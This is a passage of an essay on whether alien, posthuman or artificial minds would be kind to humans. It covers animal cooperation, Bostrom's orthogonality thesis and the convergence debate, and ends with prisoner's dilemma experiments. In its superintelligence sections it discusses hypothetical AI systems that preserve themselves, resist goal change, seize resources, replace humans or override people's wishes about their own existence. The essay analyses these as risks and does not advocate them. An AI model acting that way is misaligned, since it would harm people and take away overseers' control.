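The motives are harder to establish. Marmosets actively offer food as well as tolerating theft. An adult with food may call the young and wait for them to come and take it, according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, and in captivity family members may share up to 80 per cent of what they obtain in food-sharing tests. In some species, however, group members punish those who don't help. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's view that helpers must have some motive to help, even if it is a wish to avoid punishment. Such a helper would be acting to protect its own place in the group.

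*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* puts the share of species that breed cooperatively, with others helping parents raise their young, at about 15 to 25 per cent for birds and 3 per cent for mammals. Optimists could argue that a technological species is especially likely to share childcare, as humans do, because its young have a great deal to learn and a long childhood is easier with help. But such help has limits. Burkart and colleagues suggest that our ancestors' helpfulness spread from kin to all members of the group, which would still leave out other groups and other species.

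### Which mammals kill their own kind

Meerkats also raise their young cooperatively, and babysitters go without food to guard other meerkats' pups. Yet in a large comparison of mammals, meerkats were the most likely to be killed by their own species. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reports that other meerkats killed more than 19 per cent of the meerkats in the data.

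Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species for *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*. On average, members of the same species caused 0.30 per cent of deaths, and almost 40 per cent of the species had at least one such killing on record. Closely related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers used our position in the family tree to estimate a rate for humans. Their estimate was 2.0 per cent, nearly seven times the mammalian average and close to the rate they found for prehistoric bands and tribes.

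Species that live in groups or defend territories had higher rates of lethal violence than solitary and non-territorial ones. The social life that makes helping possible also gives animals more occasions to kill one another, which complicates the hopeful reading of the primate experiments. If a technological species has to be social, as most writers on the subject assume, the mammalian evidence means we should expect more lethal violence in its ancestry than in a solitary species. But ancestry does not determine the rate. Chimpanzees and bonobos differ strongly even though they are each other's closest relatives, and human states had lower rates than would be predicted from humans' place in the family tree.

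Gómez and colleagues included infanticide, abandonment by mothers and accidental injuries in their figures, so the percentages do not measure ferocity alone. In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) examined 100 primate species and found that mild and lethal aggression had evolved largely independently. Observers who saw few quarrels in an alien society therefore could not safely conclude that its members rarely killed.

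The data also leave out violence between species, which is closer to our own situation with extraterrestrials. Biologists usually study such violence as predation, but there are other cases. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports two encounters in Gabon in which a large party of chimpanzees attacked a smaller group of gorillas and killed an infant. The chimpanzees may have been hunting or removing competitors for food. Two attacks can't establish how common this is, but they show that members of a species can cooperate closely with each other and use that cooperation against another intelligent species.

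### Whether bigger brains bring restraint

Even if intelligence does not make animals more helpful, it might make them better at controlling their impulses. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a test of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes their two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place and then watched a person move it somewhere else. If it searched the old place, it had failed to suppress a habit. In the other, the animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. It then saw food inside a transparent cylinder and had to go round to the end without grabbing at the food through the wall.

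Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than size relative to the body. Species that live in larger groups did not clearly do better. MacLean and colleagues inferred that bigger brains had made greater self-control possible. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, so the researchers suggested that the demands of finding food had driven the change.

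Later work has weakened the connection with brain size. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) gave great tits the cylinder task in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. The birds succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, almost as often as apes, although a great tit's brain is about 0.1 per cent the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that brain size may be a poor predictor across distantly related animals, since the original sample contained few birds. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

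Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, also dispute the finding about groups. They reanalysed the primate data and concluded that the two tasks measure different abilities. The cylinder task seems to test whether an animal understands physical obstacles, and success at it correlated mostly with diet. Success at the moved-food task correlated with group size and the distance a group travels each day. They think primates in stable groups need restraint to stay together, for example by stopping to rest when the others do, and to avoid attacking an animal whose allies might join in. Their samples were small, with at most 18 species for MacLean's tasks, and they did not correct for shared ancestry because earlier studies had found that it made no difference.

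Whichever side is right, self-control is very different from benevolence. Neither task involved another animal that could gain or lose. A leopard shows self-control when it lies still until an antelope comes within reach, but it does so in order to kill. The social restraint that Dunbar and Shultz describe is more relevant, but it protects companions whom the animal needs and rivals who have allies, not weak strangers.

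### From Earth to other planets

Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, thinks we can infer a good deal about alien animals without observing any. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), he argues that natural selection must operate wherever complex life exists and that similar problems lead to similar solutions. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because flying requires some way of pushing against the air. Animals on Earth have also repeatedly evolved to live in groups because this helps them avoid predators and obtain food, and he expects the same pressures to produce social animals elsewhere.

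His case for sociality is strong. Group living has evolved many times in separate lineages, although these share a distant ancestor and so are not fully independent tests. Its advantages do not depend on anything peculiar to Earth, since predators and scarce food are likely to exist on any planet with animals. Barkow reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a solitary species, however clever its members, could hardly accumulate the knowledge needed to build a transmitter.

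They disagree about what follows from it. Barkow, who also contributed to Vakoch's collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism*, thinks a species' attitude to outsiders depends on whom its ancestors competed with. If they competed with other bands of their own kind, he would advise us to stress our friendliness in any message. If they competed with another intelligent species, he would advise us to send no information about our bodies, so that we could pretend to be members of their species. The two histories could produce equally cooperative societies.

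The philosopher Holmes Rolston is more hopeful in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* (2014), from the same collection. He points out that science is a human activity too, yet we expect aliens to discover the same physics. He thinks we might also share some ethics with them, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and being just, and writes that "the Golden Rule may be as universally true as is the theory of relativity".

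Evolution gives this idea some support. Any species whose members rely on each other's honesty would benefit from rules against lying and breaking promises. But those benefits come from dealing with partners, and a species could enforce the rules strictly among its own members while ignoring them with outsiders. The comparison with relativity also has a weakness. Relativity applies to every spaceship, even if the crew has never heard of it, but a crew can know the Golden Rule and disobey it. Even if the rule is true everywhere, we would need another reason to expect everyone to follow it.

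The optimists' best reply is that feelings often extend to cases evolution did not select for. People evolved to respond tenderly to babies, and many respond the same way to kittens, although raising a kitten does not help them pass on their genes. An alien species might feel something similar for us. But this response depends on resemblance. Kittens have round faces and large eyes, like babies, and we may have nothing that reminds an alien parent of its young. Intelligence could help if it lets a species recognize suffering in unfamiliar bodies, but that ability would come from reasoning, and selection for parental care does not guarantee it.

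### Oesterheld on the values of distant agents

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, had a more unusual reason to ask what evolved beings elsewhere want. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), he supposed that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do. When two agents reason alike, one's decision is evidence about the other's, even if they can never communicate. So if we give some weight to the goals of such agents, we have reason to think they give some weight to ours, and everyone may be better off by their own standards.

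To act on this, we would need to know what those agents value. Oesterheld suggested starting from human values and from what we know about how biological and cultural evolution produce values in general. He focused on goals that extend to distant places, since only those matter for this kind of cooperation. A being that cares only about its own children gains nothing from events in another galaxy. He therefore looked at psychological research on how people think about remote matters. When they do, they tend to give more weight to abstract ideals than to immediate self-interest.

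This narrowing is sensible for his purpose, but it creates a selection effect for ours. His agents reason about correlated decisions and care about what happens far away. If they turned out to have generous ideals, we would learn little about evolved species that do neither. The psychological evidence also comes from humans, so it again rests on a single case. An agent that promotes our goals because it expects us to promote its own is trading with us, and it could stop as soon as it concluded that our decisions were not correlated with its own.

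### When selection no longer explains the motives

Everything so far assumes that a species still has roughly the motives that natural selection gave its ancestors. This assumption is reasonable for animals and for a young technological species like ours, but it becomes doubtful once a species can edit its members' brains or replace those members with machines.

Editing its own motives need not make a species worse. A person who cares about strangers has a reason to keep caring about them, because they would be worse off if she stopped. But a person who cares only about her family has the same kind of reason to keep her preferences, and parents or rulers could choose the motives of people who have no say. The motives a species evolved are the starting point for this editing, but we can infer little from them about the motives it would end up with.

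A designed mind, such as an artificial one, may have no ancestors that raised young or shared food, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect it to care about anyone. Even two programs with identical code may be indifferent to each other, because no process ever rewarded either for helping the other. The rule is equally uninformative about any designed beings who might have made our world.

Selection could resume among such minds if they copied themselves and competed for resources. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that we cannot assume evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has done so before. In one of his scenarios, people who have moved their minds onto computers gradually hand over their thinking to specialized modules, until the economy is full of efficient processes and nobody conscious remains. In another, minds still exist but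 do nothing except work. Art, humour and play may have spread among our ancestors partly because they were hard to fake and so advertised a healthy, capable mind. If future minds could prove their abilities with less effort, those that still spent time on such activities would be at a disadvantage.

Benevolence could disappear in the same way. It may help people partly by making them trustworthy, since a partner who cares about you is less likely to cheat when you aren't looking. Minds that could inspect each other's code would need that assurance less. A population of generous minds might grow by 9 per cent a year because they spend some of their resources on others, while a population that spends nothing on others grows by 10 per cent. If the two groups started at equal size, the generous minds would make up only about 1 per cent of the total after 500 years, even if none of them became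 less kind.

The generous minds might avoid this outcome by cooperating so well that they grew faster, or by agreeing on rules that stopped the others from benefiting. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it, and that enforcing the policy might require a singleton. Cannon's argument needs decentralized power to make superhuman civilizations more compassionate, but if Bostrom is right, competition among many independent powers without common rules could remove compassion.

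## Whether greater intelligence leads to better values

If a species can redesign its own motives, we can infer little about them from its ancestry. Its intelligence might be a better guide. Many people expect a mind much cleverer than ours to work out what is right and then do it, just as they expect it to work out more physics than we know. If they are correct, ancestry hardly matters, because posthumans, extraterrestrials, machines and creators would all reach the same values once they were intelligent enough.

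### The convergence argument

People often mention this expectation in passing, but it rests on an argument with three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they are the same for every mind.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Discovering them moves a mind to act on them, strongly enough to outweigh its other aims.

Together, these premises imply that every sufficiently intelligent mind would act morally. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The argument fails if any one of the premises is false.

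The first premise is moral realism. The philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected it and held that all claims about what is objectively right or wrong are false. If Mackie is right, a superintelligence that looked for moral truths would find that there are none. A person can reject moral realism and still hold moral views. Häggström mentions Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral statements express attitudes and is as certain as any realist that nobody should stomp on babies. But on Blackburn's view, a mind with different attitudes need not be missing a fact that more intelligence would reveal.

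Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that our moral intuitions evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched independent moral truths. She takes this as a reason to doubt that such truths exist. Someone who believes in them could instead conclude that nobody knows what they are. A more intelligent species that also had to reason from evolved intuitions would face the same difficulty.

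Optimists most often leave out the third premise. A lawyer can know the Portuguese tax code perfectly without wanting to obey it. David Brink, who believes that there are moral truths and that we can know them, argues that a person could likewise know what is right without wanting to do it. Even philosophers who think moral knowledge always motivates people often mean only that it gives them *some* motivation, which laziness or greed can overcome, whereas the argument requires motivation strong enough to prevail.

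Häggström cites a 2009 survey of staff at leading philosophy departments by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 56 per cent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only 35 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves. A majority can therefore favour one premise without favouring the whole argument. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 60 per cent chance of being true, the second 70 per cent if the first is true, and the third 30 per cent if the first two are true. She should then give about a 13 per cent chance that all three are true.

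### Kant's reason and Singer's escalator

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known defence of the idea that reason itself moves us to be moral. He thought morality applied to every rational being, not only to humans, and that such a being must act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. One of his examples is a prosperous man who decides never to help anybody. Kant accepted that a world where nobody helped anyone could exist, but thought the man could not consistently will it, since he might one day need help.

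This example is a problem for anyone who hopes that very powerful minds will be kind. The man has to reject a world without help because he is vulnerable. A machine with copies of itself around many stars might be nearly certain that it would never need help from us. Kantians can reply that no finite mind can be completely certain of this. They can also appeal to Kant's principle that we must treat rational beings as ends and never merely as means, which does not depend on needing anything from them. But then the case for convergence depends on that principle, and many philosophers doubt that reason alone can establish it.

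In 2010 Chalmers considered what Kant's view that rationality brings morality would imply for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. If intelligence also brings rationality, the machines should become extraordinarily moral as well as extraordinarily intelligent. Chalmers was uncertain but leaned toward the opposite view. He noted that a system may be intelligent without being rational, and that Kant's notion of rationality may already have included morality. He also saw a drawback if Kant was right, because later machines might then reject values that we had carefully given to earlier ones.

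The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that every agent acts for purposes. He argued that an agent must therefore regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary, and so must claim a right to them. Since it claims this right simply because it is an agent, it must grant the same right to all other agents. Stuart Armstrong (2013) reports in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the computer scientist András Kornai has used this reasoning as a starting point for thinking about the morality of machines. The weak step is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, but she doesn't have to think that her opponent ought to protect it. She can want to win and understand that he wants the same without contradicting herself.

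Peter Singer's version, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), starts from people having to defend their conduct to their group. He suggested that they would persuade few others by saying that it benefited them personally. They needed reasons that others could accept, and so had to treat their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. In his view, once they did this within the tribe, they had no good reason to exclude other tribes, or even other species. Singer called this the escalator of reason, because people who start reasoning may be led further than they intended, as a child who learns to count in order to share sweets fairly may end up proving theorems about prime numbers.

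The escalator explains some things that evolution doesn't easily explain, such as campaigns on behalf of foreign slaves or farm animals. It could also carry an alien species toward concern for us. But it starts with having to justify oneself to others. Members of a social species have companions who can object to what they do, whereas a solitary machine might never have had to justify itself to anybody. Even people who start reasoning this way may not end up with wider concern. Someone who notices that he cares about his neighbour's pain but not a stranger's can restore consistency by caring about the stranger, or by deciding that only his neighbour ever mattered to him, not pain itself. Either change removes the contradiction, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer one.

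### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume thought that reason could show us what is true and how to get what we want, but could not by itself make us want anything. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume accepted that facts can change our desires. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a stream when he learns that it is poisoned, but his underlying desire for safe water does not change.

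The modern version of this separation is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictured the two as perpendicular axes of a graph, which is why he called them orthogonal. On his view, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

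Bostrom's "nearly" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, admits that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

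The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom points out that even if believing an act is wrong always gives an agent some motive to avoid it, the agent might have stronger desires, or might be extremely good at planning without ever forming the belief. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his agony to fall on Tuesdays. A very intelligent man would probably notice that his preference was arbitrary, but he might keep it anyway, as people often do with preferences they know are arbitrary, such as a favourite colour.

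Armstrong also gives positive arguments that a superintelligence could have any goal. If we could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what an action would lead to, we could connect it to an ordinary machine with any goal we liked. The machine would ask the oracle which action best served its goal and then carry it out. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why only agents with good aims could predict accurately.

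Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He also asks what would happen if designers knew about convergence and tried to prevent it. A gang that wanted a ruthless machine would try everything it could think of to keep the machine from developing a conscience. If all superintelligent machines converge on morality, every such gang must fail.

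These arguments make full convergence look unlikely, though Armstrong does not claim to have proved that humans could build a superintelligence with any goal they chose. He considers it more plausible that some large categories of goals are unreachable. That would refute the orthogonality thesis, but the unreachable goals might include kind ones as well as cruel ones. *General purpose intelligence* meets the standard for success that Armstrong set when he introduced an online draft of it, which was to force believers in convergence to argue for it and not just assume it.

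Armstrong also mentions human scientists. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, a trained microbiologist, ran the Japanese army's lethal experiments on prisoners. Such cases show that an intelligent person can be cruel, but not whether intelligence makes cruelty less common. The differences in intelligence between people are also tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence.

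### From possible minds to probable ones

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, though readers often take it for a forecast. Forecasting a mind's goals requires knowing about the process that produces it. Even if nearly all possible goals have nothing to do with human welfare, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will probably not care about us. Similarly, hardly any of the possible orders of a 52-card pack are tidy, but a new pack is nearly always in order because the factory packs it that way.

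Bostrom describes three ways to predict what an artificial mind will pursue. First, if we know what its builders want it to do, and that they are able to give it that goal, we can predict that it will pursue it. Second, if somebody makes the mind by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Third, some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect them even in a mind whose final goal we don't know.

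These methods help more with some of the four targets than with others. We can study the builders of artificial minds, and posthumans might inherit their motives from us. Bostrom would not be surprised if evolved extraterrestrials had motives concerned with food, injury and offspring, and perhaps, in a social species, loyalty to the group and resentment of free-riders. None of these motives is benevolence toward outsiders, but they make aliens easier to imagine than a machine that cares only about sand. We know of no builder or template for the creators of our world.

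The intermediate aims are the most general of Bostrom's predictors, and they give reason for concern. A machine that was indifferent to us could still seek our planet's matter and energy. A modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, because each check would make success slightly more certain. The machine might also treat us well only as long as that served its purpose.

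Bostrom adds that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He may be right, but few people would pay for such a machine. The more realistic danger is that designers will try to give a system a worthwhile goal and fail to specify it correctly. Armstrong notes that programmers sometimes give a system exactly the goal they specified and only later realize they wanted something else.

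### Müller and Michael Cannon on reflecting about goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (no connection with Lincoln Cannon) argue that warnings about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The standard argument is that a superintelligent machine could destroy us because it would be beyond human control and, according to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon say that to escape human control, the machine would need general intelligence that exceeds ours in virtually every domain. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People also think about which ends are worth pursuing, so they argue that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do this better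 than we can.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a superintelligent program for playing Go. People who worry about such a program imagine it realizing that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Both realizations require it to think about more than stones on a board. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to allow it the first kind of thought but not the second. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence threatens our existence, although they accept that less general systems could do great damage.

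Häggström replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important for the program's goal, then nothing is more important than winning. If it means more important for reducing suffering, the program can agree that many things are more important than winning and keep playing, because reducing suffering is not its goal.

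A machine deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and its present goal supplies one. If its goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, it would compare how many paperclips would result from keeping that goal and from switching to another, such as preserving ecosystems. Keeping the goal will nearly always produce more. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

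Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular. He assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, but if all the premises of the convergence argument were true, it could not have a goal like making paperclips. The dispute therefore depends on whether those premises are true. Müller and Cannon have shown that we can't assume a generally intelligent mind would never question its goals, but they haven't shown that questioning them would lead it to any particular conclusion.

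People who expect greater intelligence to lead to better values have one strong piece of evidence, which is that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström thinks people do this because they don't know clearly what they want. He may be right, but the same could be true of many other minds. A woman who gives up a promotion to spend time with her children already cared about both, and reflection changed how much weight she gave each. Evolution gave us a mix of aims, and any evolved species would probably have one too. Bostrom himself allows that an agent might have the final goal of becoming someone motivated by compassion. Reflection could make minds with mixed aims much kinder if they had some kindness to begin with, but it would do less for a machine with one simple goal.

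Armstrong suggested to Häggström that as a mind reflects and improves itself, its goals might settle at a single point, as the convergence argument implies, or almost anywhere, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. They might also settle at one of a limited number of points, depending on where they started. In that case, the starting values would matter a great deal, even though they would not survive unchanged.

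### Lincoln Cannon's semi-orthogonality

Lincoln Cannon argues that superhuman civilizations would be compassionate, but he takes a more moderate view than convergence. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (Cannon, 2012), he objected that the limits on an intelligent agent's purposes, which Bostrom called weak, are strong. He argued that a simple mind is incapable of innumerable purposes, and that innumerable purposes undermine whoever pursues them, so no agent with such a purpose can continue for long as it is. Bostrom's example was a mind that wants to become stupid, and Cannon extended the point to agents that destroy their surroundings.

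Two years later, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (Cannon, 2014), he wrote that Bostrom's qualifications seem, strictly speaking, to defeat the thesis. But he still saw value in a modified version, since final goals could vary far more than we would guess from the minds we know. He developed this version in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015), which argues that more complex minds can have a wider range of goals, but that some goals always remain impossible. The structure of a mind may rule out even simple goals. Humans, for example, may be incapable of some of the goals that butterflies have, despite being more intelligent.

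Bostrom and Armstrong had already granted most of this, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis. These limits also give little reason to expect a superintelligence to be kinder. The limit on complexity rules out elaborate goals only for simple minds, so it doesn't rule them out for a superintelligence. The limit on self-undermining goals does apply to a superintelligence, but it excludes only goals that ruin the agent itself, not goals that ruin others. A machine that counts sand could do so for a billion years, and would have good reason to look after itself so that it could continue.

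Cannon also argues, according to the topic page *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* on his website, that a superintelligence that lasts probably faces other limits, including a need for cooperation and decentralization. The page connects this with his Compassion Argument. But this repeats the survival argument, so it has the same difficulties with singletons and with civilizations that cooperate only among themselves.

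Cannon warns that too many people carelessly assume the goals of extraterrestrial, artificial or posthuman superintelligence will be compatible with ours, and that this carelessness could lead to suffering and destruction. This warning is consistent with the Compassion Argument, which concerns decentralized civilizations that survive, but it means that he does not expect intelligence alone to make a mind safe.

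### If the convergence argument is sound

Even if all three premises are true and every superintelligence acts on the moral truths, we need a further premise about what those truths require to conclude that it would treat us well. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) describes one way those truths might not favor humans. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe completely, a superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that could transform what it wanted. But humans might be irrelevant to that purpose, and even a machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside.

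Convergence could therefore cancel the benefits of good design as well as the harms of bad design. Suppose that without convergence, careful designers have an 80 per cent chance of producing a machine that is good for us, careless designers have a 20 per cent chance, and the moral truths have a 50 per cent chance of being good for us. If every machine converges on those truths, both groups of designers have a 50 per cent chance.

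Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then want to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so it would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies, of which there are about a hundred billion, so that only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure is lost. But this compromise would be possible only if we could choose the machine's values. If moral truths outweighed all its other aims, it would have no reason to leave us the Milky Way.

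Müller and Cannon think some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate this, and they say extinction might not involve harming anyone. They add that if extinction really were best, we should probably stop calling it a risk.

Baum and colleagues describe how impartial extraterrestrials might reach a similar verdict about us. People associate impartial concern for everyone with peace, and Baum and colleagues think this is because humans are so alike. Conflict makes nearly all of us less happy, so anyone who wants to maximize human happiness will try to avoid it. But extraterrestrials might differ from us so much that what is best for everyone would not include what is best for us.

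Baum and colleagues describe one case in which a civilization values civilizations for their own sake and wants as many, or as wide a variety, as possible. It would normally want us to survive. But if it saw how fast we are expanding and how many species we have destroyed, it might conclude that we would one day threaten its other neighbours. It would then have a reason to destroy us early, since that would become harder as we spread. Distant observers might already be able to detect our expansion, because greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of the Earth's atmosphere. Baum and colleagues also point out that a few humans have argued, out of concern for ecosystems, that the Earth would be better off without people.

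They give no probabilities for any of this. An impartial civilization with great power would usually have gentler options, such as warning us or confining us to our solar system, and it should prefer these if it valued our lives equally with others'. The case still shows that impartial concern does not guarantee our safety, because it would protect us only when our survival did not seem to harm others too much.

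### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In those cases somebody sacrifices us to benefit others. In 2017 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a machine that might end humanity for our own sake. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that knows far more than we do, reasons better about ethics, and is benevolent, with no hidden aims. People have come to accept it as an authority on moral questions.

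The machine studies conscious life on Earth and finds much more suffering than happiness. It gives preventing suffering priority over creating pleasure, and it knows that nobody suffers from never having existed. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on the planet. It also finds that humans are incapable of seeing this, because evolution gave us a powerful craving to go on existing that keeps us from judging our situation fairly. Since the machine is benevolent, it decides to act. It could do so without killing anyone, by preventing new births.

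Metzinger offered this as a way of thinking about ethics and risk, not as a prediction. Each step is open to dispute. Many philosophers think that happiness can outweigh suffering, and most people say they are glad to be alive. The machine would attribute their gladness to the craving. That reasoning is suspect, because it lets the machine dismiss the people who know best what their lives are like, but it isn't absurd. We don't always trust a gambler who says he is happy with his losses, and a mind that understood us much better than we understand ourselves might sometimes be right to overrule us.

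The machine in this story acts for our sake, so it is benevolent. But the definition of benevolence doesn't specify what is good for others, and the machine has decided this for itself. Similarly, a vet who puts down a dog in pain acts for the dog's sake, but she uses her own judgement of when a dog's life is worth living, and the dog might have preferred to stay alive.

A machine more intelligent than us might act on its values and produce an outcome that horrifies us. If there are moral truths, the machine may have found them, and the outcome would be right. It may also have made a mistake, as benevolent people often do. If there are no moral truths, its values conflict with ours, and it is the stronger party. We would face the same outcome in every case. A creator might also have a different standard from ours and allow harm for reasons we don't know.

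The gap would partly close if the mind gave weight to what others want for themselves. Kant would have denied that we can treat people as ends while overriding their considered wishes about their own existence. A machine that respected those wishes might tell us its conclusion, argue for it and then leave the decision to us. So anyone who hopes that an unobserved mind will be good to us has to expect something more specific than benevolence, namely that it will both care about us and let us have a say in what our good is.

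## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation in humans and AI systems

Experiments can test whether more intelligent players treat each other better in games played for money or points. This is a narrower question than the one philosophers argue about, which is what a far more intelligent mind would want. Economists have run these experiments with students for decades, and in the last few years computer scientists have had AI systems play the same games.

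### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Three economists used these payoffs at the University of Warwick:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 each | player 12, partner 50 |
| Player defects | player 50, partner 12 | 25 each |

Defecting earns a player more in the current round whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn much less than two cooperators. In the repeated version, the same pair plays several rounds, so a player can punish a defection later. Suppose that each round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, and that the partner will cooperate until the first defection and then never again. A player who defects gains 2 points now but loses 23 in each later round, for an average total loss of 69 points over the three more rounds expected.

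The public goods game has more players. In one version, four players have 100 points each and may contribute them to a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 back, and each of the others also gets 50. Everyone ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. A lone free-rider, who keeps her points while the others contribute, ends with 250.

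Both games measure cooperation under given incentives, which is at most a partial sign of benevolence. A selfish player with some foresight will cooperate in a long match, and a kind one may defect because she expects her partner to defect. Choices that can't bring any return, such as a move in the last round or a gift to someone who can't repay it, are more informative.

### Students who score higher on tests

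*Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, by the economist Garett Jones (2008), compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The result held up under several checks. But universities with high scores also differ in other ways, such as their students' wealth, and an average doesn't show which students cooperated.

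Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided this problem by sorting the students themselves. Students at Warwick took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play for money against others with similar scores. The economists did not tell the students how they had formed the groups, and only one or two of the about 100 they asked afterwards guessed. Each session lasted 45 minutes. Students had a new partner for each match, and after each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the match would continue.

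Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few matches. The high-scoring group's rate then climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the other group's stayed at about 40 per cent. In sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, cooperation rose among both. Proto and colleagues think the higher scorers may have taught the others to cooperate by reliably punishing defections.

The gap grew because students in the low-scoring group more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them the extra 2 points but lost their partner's goodwill. When a partner defected, the high-scoring students nearly always defected in return, if anything more often than the low scorers did.

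The advantage also vanished in some games. One was the stag hunt, in which two players earn 48 each if they both hunt a stag. A lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 25. Because a player who deserts a successful stag hunt loses points at once, neither is tempted to do so, and both groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating. In another game, the battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they coordinate, and whenever they do, one earns more than the other. Both groups learned to take turns, and the high scorers learned only slightly sooner.

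When the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma was cut from 75 to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated at similar, low rates, apart from one unusual session. The payoffs help to explain this. Compared with defecting throughout, a player who opens by cooperating loses 13 points if her partner always defects. If her partner cooperates until betrayed, she gains 67 points in the longer matches but only 21 in the shorter ones. Opening with cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks at least 16 per cent of partners are cooperative in the longer matches, or 38 per cent in the shorter ones.

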